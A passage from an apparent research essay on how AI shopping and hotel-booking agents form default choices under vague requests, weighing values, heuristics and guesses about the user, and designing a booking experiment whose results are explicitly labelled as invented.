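Researchers therefore need some runs that ask only for a choice and others that ask for a reason first. If the agent books B in 60% of the choice-only runs and 75% of the reason-first runs, 60% is the better estimate of what it does for a user who never asks why. The attribute-change test has to use the same format as the explanations it checks, because a reason given in one format may not explain a choice made in the other.

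## Values, heuristics or guesses about the user

An agent's explanation may not name the cause of its choice, so researchers also have to look for causes in the pattern of its choices. But one pattern can fit several causes. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 22 configurations of shopping agents had to fill baskets within a budget. 85% of the results complied when the request set a cap, and 87% when it gave an explicit range. When the request was to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, and the agents often spent too little.

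Suppose a user asks an agent to spend around $50 and it picks a basket that costs $35. The agent may value saving money, follow a heuristic that treats any budget figure as a ceiling, or guess that a user who says "around $50" will be glad to pay less.

### The case for each reading

In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' sense of the term, an agent with a value must show the same preference wherever the principle applies, but it needs no feelings. The best evidence of such a value is that most models favoured lower prices in mock shops and hotel bookings, and usually chose the coffee with the lowest unit price when product details were free.

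Whether such a pattern is enough depends on what a preference is. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts two views. In classical economics, a preference has its own content, such as a desire for pleasure, and choices follow from it. In revealed preference theory, a preference is only a formal description of choices. The value reading requires something like the classical view, because a value is supposed to explain an agent's choices as well as summarise them.

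The heuristic reading assumes much less. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes a rule called Take The Best, using the example of a person guessing which of two German cities is larger.

1. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. Otherwise, recall the most reliable cue to size, such as having a football team in the top league.
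3. If the person knows that one city has a team but doesn't know of a team in the other, choose the city with the team and stop.
4. If the cue doesn't separate them, try the next most reliable cue, and choose at random if none does.

The rule bases each decision on a single cue. In computer simulations, it was at least as fast and accurate as methods that combine all the cues, including multiple regression, so a heuristic can serve a user well.

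Shopping agents often behaved as if they followed such a rule. They responded more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. In the web tasks, agents also stopped searching once they found an item they could justify. People use shortcuts partly because their time and memory are limited, but Cherep and colleagues point out that agents are strongly biased even without those constraints. Perhaps the models learned the shortcuts from text written by people who needed them.

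An agent's job is to spend someone else's money, so its defaults may be guesses about what that person wants. A human assistant who books a cheap room for a stranger may love luxury but expect most travellers to want to save. Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that social codes can lead people to act as if they had preferences they don't have. Working for a user could have a similar effect on an agent. ACES told agents to judge what would suit a typical person, and brief descriptions of the user have overturned many defaults.

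More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent could guess that the user wants good value and then use Take The Best to find it. The tests below help show which part of such an explanation accounts for the agent's choices.

### Five tests

The table shows what should happen if each reading were the whole explanation.

| Test | Value | Heuristic | Guess about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the format or position | Default survives | Default changes if the rule depends on what comes first or stands out | Default survives unless the change is a clue about the user |
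| Vary how much one option is better | A large enough gain outweighs a loss | A fixed order or cut-off decides | Gains and losses count as they would for a typical user |
| Make searching costlier | Agent drops the least useful facts first | Agent skips the same facts whatever they are worth | Agent buys the facts it thinks the user would pay for |
| Move to another domain | The same principle applies | The rule applies wherever its cue appears | Default follows what people usually want there |
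| Describe the user differently | Some of the default remains where the choice is still open | Default changes only if the cues or their order change | Default changes to fit the new user |

### Changing the format or position

Most models kept favouring lower prices and better reviews when researchers changed the format of the hotel tasks, but the strength of these preferences changed a lot. So the direction of these preferences looks more like a value than their strength does. The clearest evidence against a value comes from the five models that nearly always booked the first hotel, since a rule about position explains almost all their choices. The web tasks lack a similar test for position effects because nobody shuffled the listings.

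Human preferences often fail the same test. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

- bet 1: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- bet 2: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

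On average, both bets win 9 chips:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they asked more for bet 2 about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen bet 1, 87% put a higher price on bet 2.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit such findings. They offered real incentives, controlled for order and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. An agent whose willingness to pay changes with the layout of a hotel card has no fixed exchange rate between money and quality, but if Slovic is right, it may still have preferences of much the same kind as people's.

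### Smooth trade-offs or a fixed order

The first agent in the New York example values hotel B's better guest score at $60, so it should switch to F once B costs over $60 more than F. An agent that uses Take The Best with guest score as its first cue would book B at any price. With price as its first cue, it would book F even to save one dollar. Raising B's price in steps would distinguish the three agents.

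The agents in the shop experiments mostly resembled the two rule-followers. In the hotel tasks, Kireyev found that patterns varied by model. GPT-5.4's likelihood of booking a room fell steeply and fairly steadily as the price rose. Price hardly affected Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B up to about $200, but above that they became less likely to book, which looks more like a cut-off.

Asking for a choice may itself encourage a fixed order of priorities. Slovic describes a problem with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people tend to choose by the most important attribute, which is easier than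 weighing attributes against each other and easier to justify.

The shop and hotel experiments also asked for choices, so they may overstate how rigidly agents rank attributes. A researcher could instead hide F's price and ask the agent what price would make F as good as B.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured how six models trade off money against a user's comfort. They told the models to make all of the user's decisions and to answer each offer with only "yes" or "no". In one scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting. The user has no other plans that day and can wait in a room with snacks and a toilet. The other scenarios involve walking to a new location, waiting for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, and accepting a painful electric shock in an experiment.

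Cedro and colleagues repeated each offer five times, with rewards from €0.10 to €1,000. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined the price of an inconvenience as the reward at which a model accepts half the time.

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
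| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Much of this behaviour looks like a coherent trade-off. Most models refused small rewards and accepted large ones, with a clear switching point. All except Mixtral required a larger reward for a late meal than for an equally long wait at an appointment, which makes sense if hunger adds to the inconvenience. Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek also accepted smaller rewards than GPT-4o and Claude for every inconvenience, which would fit each model having a general way of weighing money against comfort. However, the four prompts share much of their wording, so this consistency is only weak evidence that the same preferences would appear in a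 different domain.

Cedro and colleagues also observe that a 5 km walk takes about an hour and that five of the six models, all except GPT-4o, priced it similarly to an hour's wait. The prices are similar only in the sense that they differ by a few euros. Gemini priced the walk at about 13 times the wait, while GPT-4o priced it at about four times the wait.

Other answers fit a crude rule better. Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours. Llama's price for a one-hour wait was already €0.96, so the other four hours added almost nothing. Its price also stayed the same when the researchers changed the type of appointment or mentioned the user's gender. The prompt listed euros and cents separately, so Llama may have accepted any offer of at least one whole euro.

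Every model had at least one scenario in which it rejected or undervalued a reward that came with no inconvenience. For example, some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious. People can be just as wary of free money. These refusals may come from a belief about the offer, so they don't show that a model cares little about money.

DeepSeek tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting but accept nearby amounts, which is harder to justify. Having the models reason in writing before answering greatly reduced both problems and removed the refusals of free money in DeepSeek and GPT-4o, though it also made the switching points noisier. The oddest choices therefore seem to come partly from having to answer in one word.

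### When searching costs more

Tool-Lab gives the most direct evidence on search costs. It favours a heuristic, because agents with a vague goal often didn't pay the $10 fee to see the coffee's weight. But they may have judged that the weight wasn't worth $10, and we can't rule that out without a test at a much lower fee. ACES and PriceBench had no search costs, so they don't provide evidence on this question. In the web tasks, searching required only extra steps, yet agents still stopped early.

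The form of the question may also affect which facts an agent looks up, for example when it has to price a coffee instead of choosing one. Slovic describes an experiment with Mouselab, a program that records which hidden facts people uncover. Among people whose preferences reversed, those setting a price for a bet spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs than those choosing between bets.

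### Thirty everyday tasks

If an agent holds a value, that value should influence different kinds of choices, such as which headphones to buy, which flight to book and how much to tip at a restaurant. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of decisions, with 30 tasks that included choosing a flight, editing an email, dividing a donation and writing code. The researchers expected each task to bring out one of seven values, such as privacy, environmentalism or financial priorities, but gave no instruction to follow any of them.

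In August and September 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each completed 30 tasks 100 times. In September, 100 people in the United States completed each task once. People differed significantly from at least some of the models on all 30 tasks, and from all six models on 21. The difference was significant in 166 of the 180 comparisons between one model and the group of people. The models differed among themselves on 27 tasks, and on seven of those every model differed from every other.

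| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always did, the others at most 5% of the time |
| Buy a battery for $15.00 from a shop that protects user data or $12.50 from one that sells it | 70% paid for privacy | All six always did |
| Choose among four flights, with the greenest costing more | 28% chose the greenest | Llama 3.1 and Claude about 50%, the others 0% to 17% |
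| Calculate a restaurant bill with a tip | 19.1% tip on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
| Split ten students into two study groups | 6.2 points between the groups' average test scores | 4.6 for GPT-4o, 17.2 to 28.0 for the others |
| Suggest the next language for a Spanish speaker | 56% said English | None ever did |

The number of significant differences often overstates how far apart people and models were. As in the shop experiments, the comparison is between many different people and repeated answers from one model. All six models always paid for privacy and most people did too, but the difference was still statistically significant.

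Arunasalam and colleagues want an assistant to learn its own user's preferences rather than imitate the mixture of human choices. For example, if 60% of people would buy the greener product, the assistant should find out whether its user is one of them. Buying it 60% of the time would not match any particular user's preferences.

The results count against a general value of frugality. Five models almost never paid $5 (11%) more at the farmers' market, yet all five always paid $2.50 (20%) more for privacy. Gemini never chose the greenest flight, but it left the largest tips of any model. One could explain each exception with a separate value, such as privacy or generosity, but then the explanation would predict nothing about the next task.

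The disagreement is partly about definitions. Arunasalam and colleagues define implicit values as principles that guide decisions "in a given context", so a single task can reveal one. Under a stricter definition, a value must guide choices across several situations, and few of the 30 tasks test the same principle in a comparable way.

Heuristics and guesses about the user explain some of the results more simply than values do. A model that sorts the students by score and cuts the list in half will separate strong students from weak ones, even if it has no preference for grouping them by ability. The models never suggested English, perhaps because the request was in English and they assumed the learner already spoke it.

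Arunasalam and colleagues later retested some of the tasks. Rewording the prompt left most outcomes unchanged, but reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models, though never enough to match people's. Since 19 of the 30 tasks had no ordered options, order can't account for all the differences between models and people.

Several of the studies tested GPT-4o, though not always the same version. It favoured cheaper products in the shop experiments and rarely paid extra at the farmers' market. But it always paid extra for privacy, and its choices implied that it would pay about three times as much as human guests for access to a hotel club. To test whether its trade-off between price and quality is the same across different kinds of purchase, a researcher would have to measure each kind in the same way. Kireyev's method could do this, but he has validated it only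 for hotels.

### Describing the user differently

Agents usually choose cheaper products when told that the user has a tight budget. This is consistent with the agent guessing what the user wants, but an agent with values of its own might also follow such a clear hint. Descriptions that leave the user's wishes open are more informative. Money.ca reports a study in which information about a shopper's socio-economic status could lead agents to recommend more expensive products. A coding agent that suggests Chinese vendors when the user writes in Chinese may likewise be guessing where the software will run.

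However, many reactions to such details are hard to explain as sensible guesses about the user. In Cedro and colleagues' waiting scenario, Claude's price fell from €11.09 to €8.87 when the prompt described the user as female and to €8.57 when it described the user as male. GPT-4o's price rose from €5.32 to €6.39 for a female user and €6.15 for a male user. For these models, mentioning gender at all mattered more than which gender it was. This looks like sensitivity to wording, because a belief about how men and women differ should separate the two prices.

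The language of the prompt had an even larger effect. Llama required €0.96 to wait an hour when prompted in English and €6.14 in French, and in Chinese it refused even €1,000. Cedro and colleagues found that differences in the cost of living don't clearly explain the pattern.

A model can also adjust too little when it guesses what the user wants. When Arunasalam and colleagues placed the restaurant in Japan, the models tipped only slightly less, although people in Japan consider tipping rude. The task asked for a total that included a tip, which may be why the models still added one.

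None of these studies compared an agent's choices with its own predictions about users. A researcher could describe a traveller to a model and ask it to book a room for them and, in separate runs, to predict which room they would book. If the default is a guess about the user, the bookings and predictions should change together as the description changes. If the agent keeps booking a cheaper room than it predicts the traveller would choose, something else is influencing it.

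### Preference or learned association

GPT-5.4 favours certain hotel chains. This could be a real preference, or the model could have learned in training to associate their names with good hotels. Kireyev concedes that behaviour alone can't show which is true, but argues that the distinction makes no difference to someone who uses the agent, since the chain gets the booking either way.

The reply is correct for bookings that researchers have already observed, because the user pays the same price and sleeps in the same room whatever caused the agent's choice. The reply also justifies measuring defaults before anyone has explained them. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how strongly each shopping model responds to position, labels and product attributes. Users could consult the dashboards without knowing what causes these responses.

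The objection also relies on too sharp a distinction between the two possibilities. People learn many of their preferences too, so what an agent learns in training can still be a preference. It matters more whether the agent uses the chain's name as evidence of something else, such as clean rooms, or favours the name regardless. Researchers can partly separate these by supplying the missing fact, as Song and colleagues did when they added a price to both products. That removed most of Tulu 3 8B's lean towards the preferred shop but very little of Qwen3.5 27B's.

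The recognition rule in the first step of Take The Best can't explain many brand preferences, because it applies only when the chooser recognises one option and not the other. The models surely recognise both Walmart and Target, yet far more of them preferred Walmart. The rule would better explain why an agent picks a famous brand over one it has never encountered.

Looking inside a model might also fail to show whether its choices come from values, heuristics or guesses about the user. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) argues that an agent can encode how good an action is without using that information to choose. A researcher who found a signal for "good hotel" inside GPT-5.4 would therefore have to alter the signal and check whether the model's bookings changed.

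### When the difference matters

The same bookings can support different predictions about a new kind of purchase, depending on why the agent made them. Suppose an agent that always books cheap hotels has to buy a child's car seat. If it values saving money above most other things, it should choose a cheap seat. If it follows a rule of taking the lowest price, it should choose the cheapest seat even when a much safer one costs one dollar more. But if it books cheap hotels because it thinks most travellers want them, it may well buy an expensive seat, since it could expect most parents to put safety first.

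The cause also affects which remedy will work. If the agent has guessed wrong about the user, the user can correct it or the agent can ask. Arunasalam and colleagues suggest that assistants should ask about values more often and remember the answers. In their study, only GPT-4o and Gemini ever asked for details, occasionally checking how much to tip or which stocks interested the user.

If the agent follows a heuristic, more information about the user may not help. A shop could instead put the unit price beside the package price, so that an agent that looks at only one number sees a more useful one. If the agent has a stable preference of its own, users may have to state theirs in every request unless the developer retrains the model.

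For the user who wanted to spend around $50, giving an explicit range of $45 to $55 would help distinguish the possible explanations for the agent's choices. An agent that had taken "around" to mean "at most" should choose baskets throughout the range. An agent that values saving money should stay close to $45. An agent that expects users to want the cheapest basket should also stay close to $45, but it should spend more if it learns that the money is on a gift card that expires tonight.

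## A complete experiment for one purchase

The experiment below gives an agent the full range of requests, from a named hotel to just "book a hotel", and measures how it trades price against quality. None of the experiments above does both. The proposed experiment uses hotels B and F from the New York example, and all its results are invented.

The page lists only these two hotels, B and F, which are both four-star hotels in Midtown under $300. Both therefore fit every request that leaves the choice open, and only the wording changes between those requests. If the page listed all six hotels, a request with those three constraints would leave two options and a request with no constraints would leave six, so the agent might book differently because it had more to choose from.

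### Five requests

1. Named hotel: "Book Hotel F in New York for the night of 12 March."
2. Constraints and a rule: "Book a four-star hotel in Midtown, New York, for the night of 12 March, for less than $300. If more than one fits, take the cheapest."
3. Constraints without a rule: "Book a four-star hotel in Midtown, New York, for the night of 12 March, for less than $300."
4. Purpose only: "Book a hotel in New York for the night of 12 March. I'm going to a friend's birthday party."
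5. Bare request: "Book a hotel in New York for the night of 12 March."

The first two rungs check that the agent can read the page and follow instructions. F is always the cheaper hotel. If the instructions always called for F, an agent that booked it every time would pass both checks. So in half the runs on rung 1 the instructions name Hotel B, and in half the runs on rung 2 they end with "take the one with the best guest score", which is always B.

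Any purpose gives the agent information about the user. A job interview might suggest that an employer is paying, and an anniversary might suggest that the user wants a treat. The researcher should therefore write several ordinary purposes and pick one at random for each run.

### What stays fixed and what varies

Everything except the request stays the same on every rung, including the hotels' names, photos and star ratings, the page layout, and the model version, reasoning setting and tools. The harness also has to stay the same, because in tests by Huang and colleagues, the rate at which agents asked for information varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points).

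Each run starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The researcher also mixes runs from different rungs in random order over the same days. If all the bare requests ran last and the provider updated the model just before them, the effect of the update would look like an effect of vagueness.

Three things vary at random:

- Position: B is at the top of the page in half the runs and F in the other half.
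- Prices and scores: F costs between $185 and $205, and B costs $5 to $85 more. B's guest score is 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than F's. The midpoints are the original gaps of $45 and 0.4 points.
- Wording: each rung has ten paraphrases, built on the same ten openings ("Book", "Please find and book" and so on). As with the rewritten research questions, someone has to check that no paraphrase adds or removes a detail.

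The researcher draws the pages once and uses them on every rung, so an unusually good offer from B affects all rungs equally.

Random prices can still carry unintended information. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 packaged products. When a product's price was higher, the model also gave higher guesses for what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. The hotel page shows both prices, so the agent doesn't have to guess the competitor's, but it may still assume that a more expensive room is a better one. Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works, which makes sense when the model is standing in for human subjects. Here it would change the request being tested, because real users don't tell their agents that the prices are randomised.

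### Three controls

The first control is for length. Rungs 3 and 4 are about 50% longer than the bare request, so an agent might react to the extra words rather than their meaning. The control adds an irrelevant sentence to the bare request, such as "My calendar app has a blue icon." This brings it to 19 words, the same as rung 4 and one more than rung 3.

Evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant text affects a model's behaviour. At every step of a test in *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a financial agent run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 received legal boilerplate that contained no instructions. The boilerplate had a small but detectable effect on its behaviour, and repeating the agent's actual instructions had an effect about ten times as large. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), telling models whether a patient's case number was odd or even caused no systematic shift in how they allocated treatment.

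The added sentence must not contain advice. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the filler for some tasks included an instruction to consider both groups and explain the choice briefly. In a hotel experiment, an instruction like "consider both hotels" could change the booking by itself.

The second control adds "Price does not matter" to the bare request. If the agent still favours the cheaper hotel, it prefers low prices even when explicitly allowed to ignore them. But the sentence also draws attention to price and suggests that the user is probably well off. Gui and Toubia found that mentioning a competing product in a prompt made it artificially prominent in the model's decisions. Adding "Guest scores do not matter" instead would show whether the agent ignores whichever attribute the user dismisses.

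The third control adds "You may ask me one question before booking." *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for data-science tasks, giving agents each task in full, in an ambiguous version, and in the ambiguous version with one question allowed. When they could not ask, the five agents tried to predict the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of the runs where the target was ambiguous, and never mentioned the ambiguity. In the hotel experiment, the run ends when the agent asks a question, and the researcher counts the question as a third outcome beside B and F.

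### "Use your best judgment"

None of the five requests tells the agent how to handle missing information. The prompt in Allouah and colleagues' shop experiments did, asking the agent to state its assumptions about the user and to "use your best judgment". That phrase gives the agent permission to decide alone, which discourages questions, and suggests that some choices are wiser than others, which may favour the better-rated hotel.

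The prompt that Matsnev used for shopping agents pushes in the opposite direction. It tells the agent to be "meticulous" about anything the goal leaves open, and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. An agent could easily book immediately under the first prompt and ask a question under the second, even if the user made the same request.

Stoisser and colleagues found this kind of effect when they varied how freely agents could ask questions. With permissive prompts, agents asked needless questions about clear tasks, and with conservative prompts, they silently guessed on ambiguous ones. No combination of model and prompt avoided both problems.

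A researcher who wants to use such a phrase should therefore add it as another condition to a random half of the bare requests. If it appeared only on the vaguer rungs, where it sounds most natural, the researcher could not separate its effect from that of vagueness.

### Fitting one equation to three rungs

Rungs 1 and 2 each have one right answer, so the researcher reports the percentage of correct bookings. The other three rungs go into a single logit choice model, in which d is B's advantage in utility over F:

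d = (k + kᵣ) + (a + aᵣ) × order + (b + bᵣ) × price gap + (g + gᵣ) × score gap

Here order is 1 when B is on top and −1 when F is. The terms a, b and g are the weights on position, price and guest score on rung 3, and k covers anything else that makes B more attractive, such as its name. The terms with a small r are the interactions. They are the changes in these weights from rung 3 to rung r, so they are zero on rung 3.

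A vaguer request may also make the agent less decisive, which shrinks all its weights together. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that researchers who study human choices can misinterpret weights for this reason, and recommend reporting the scale of the weights for every group, along with rescaled weights.

One way to do this is to rewrite the equation so that it estimates willingness to pay directly, a form that Hess and Train (2017) compare with several others. Leaving out position and k, it becomes:

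d = λᵣ × (wᵣ × score gap − price gap)

On rung r, λᵣ is the agent's decisiveness and wᵣ is the number of dollars it will pay for one more point of guest score. The experiment tests whether w changes from rung to rung, regardless of whether λ does.

### Invented results

Suppose the agent books the right hotel in all 50 runs on rung 1 and in 49 of 50 on rung 2, which shows that it can read the page. The table gives invented results for the other conditions, with 4,000 runs each. To keep the arithmetic short, this agent ignores position and sees no other difference between the hotels. B's share is for the original prices and scores, and in the last row it covers only the runs where the agent made a booking.

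| Request | Price weight (per dollar) | Score weight (per point) | Willingness to pay for one point | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 3: constraints, no rule | −0.032 | 3.6 | $113 (± $15) | 50% |
| Rung 4: purpose only | −0.016 | 1.8 | $113 (± $30) | 50% |
| Rung 5: bare request | −0.016 | 2.8 | $175 (± $40) | 60% |
| Bare request, useless sentence | −0.015 | 2.6 | $173 (± $40) | 59% |
| Bare request, "price does not matter" | −0.002 | 3.0 | no useful estimate | 75% |
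| Bare request, may ask | −0.016 | 2.0 | $125 (± $40) | 52% |

Between rungs 3 and 4, the weights on price and quality both fall by half. The agent still pays $113 for a point, so it is making the same trade-off less consistently. With this many runs, both interactions are statistically significant, and someone who looked only at them might mistakenly report that the agent cares less about price and quality when it knows only the purpose of the trip.

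Counting bookings at a single price can also mislead. If B costs $80 more than F instead of $45, d is −1.12 on rung 3 and −0.56 on rung 4:

- rung 3: (−0.032 × 80) + (3.6 × 0.4) = −1.12, so B's share is 25%
- rung 4: (−0.016 × 80) + (1.8 × 0.4) = −0.56, so B's share is 36%

B gains 11 points although the agent's trade-off is the same. Noisier choices pull every share towards 50%, which helps whichever hotel was losing.

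The trade-off does change on rung 5. The agent pays $175 for a point, and the difference from rung 4 is larger than chance would usually produce. The agent pays $62 more per point than on rung 3, even though its score weight is lower (2.8 against 3.6), because its price weight has fallen by a larger proportion. Comparing only the raw score weights would wrongly suggest that the agent cares less about guest scores on rung 5.

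This default appears only on the lowest rung. Mentioning a birthday party removes it, although the party gives no obvious reason to save money. A researcher who tested only rungs 3 and 4 would have found no change, and one who skipped rung 4 might have concluded that the default appears as soon as the user drops the constraints. When the user says nothing else, the agent books B ten more times in every 100 at the original prices, which adds an average of $4.50 a night.

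The useless sentence barely changes the result, so the effect of mentioning the party comes from its content rather than the added length. "Price does not matter" raises B's share to 75%, so the agent was still giving some weight to price under the bare request. The price weight in that row is too close to zero for a useful dollar figure, so it is better to report the weights and the share.

When the agent is allowed to ask a question, it asks one in 30% of runs, books B in 36% and books F in 34%. Compared with the bare request, it books B 24 fewer times in every 100 runs and F only six fewer. As before, the agent might ask mainly when it is inclined to spend more, or being allowed to ask might have changed how it chooses. The dollar estimates, $175 and $125, are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

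The researcher should choose the main comparison, such as rung 5 against rung 4, before the experiment. Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If the conditions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% level more than half the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends registering one or a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for their number, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

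### How many runs

Suppose the main question is whether B's share rises from 50% on one rung to 60% on another. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, uses the standard approximation, which gives the number of runs for each condition:

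n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.49 measures how much single bookings vary, and the denominator is the square of the change. Halving the change to five points therefore roughly quadruples the number of runs needed per condition, to about 1,560.

Earlier, about 200 runs of each model were enough to measure a gap to within ten points, but reliably detecting a ten-point gap takes more. With 200 runs per condition, a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

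The 385 runs are enough to detect the change in B's share, but not to estimate willingness to pay. With 385 runs, the margin of error on the $175 estimate would be about $125 either way, too wide to detect the change from $113, so the invented experiment has 4,000 runs per condition. Wider gaps in price and score would reduce the number of runs needed, because each booking would give more information about the weights.

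No standard number of runs suits every study. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) originally gave fixed numbers for tests of brand recommendations, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they were based on synthetic data. (Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells a product based on the method.) In the corrected analysis, one or two runs per question were enough to distinguish reliably among 250 questions. But for five versions of one question about a gift, even five runs each gave a reliability of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rungs of a ladder are more like those five versions than the 250 questions, so it is safer to choose the number of runs from a small pilot than to copy it from another study.

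### More hotels, not only more runs

The calculation assumes 385 independent runs. If every run uses B and F, the researcher learns a lot about how the agent chooses between those two hotels but little about how it chooses between others. The agent may like B's name, or the photo of F may be dark, and another thousand runs with the same pair would not remove the effect of such details.

*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions.

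Reusing the same material can make scores vary much more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on maths problems made from templates, each of which produces many versions of a problem. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten.

The standard correction multiplies the required number of runs by the design effect:

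design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per pair of hotels, and ρ measures how alike the results from one pair are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different pairs) to 1 (identical). Suppose a pilot gives ρ = 0.3. The table shows what each rung then needs to match 385 independent runs.

| Runs per pair of hotels | Design effect | Pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
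| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 170 | 850 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 129 | 2,580 |

No number of runs on a single pair provides enough evidence about hotels in general. The design effect for 385 runs of B and F is about 116, so for this purpose they are equivalent to about three independent runs.

Showing each pair on every rung reduces the problem, because a hotel with an attractive photo has that advantage on every rung. Some of the problem remains, since vagueness may change the agent's choice for some pairs and not for others. The pilot should therefore measure how much the change between rungs varies from pair to pair. The analysis also has to keep each pair's runs together, as Kireyev did by resampling whole hotel pairs when he calculated his margins of error.

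The full experiment would therefore replace B and F with a few hundred pairs of four-star Midtown hotels under $300. In each pair, one hotel would be more expensive and better rated than the other. The same reasoning applies to the paraphrases and purposes. Even then, the results would cover only the kind of hotel in the pairs. When the user states no preference, an agent may show a default for $200 rooms but not for $60 hostel beds.
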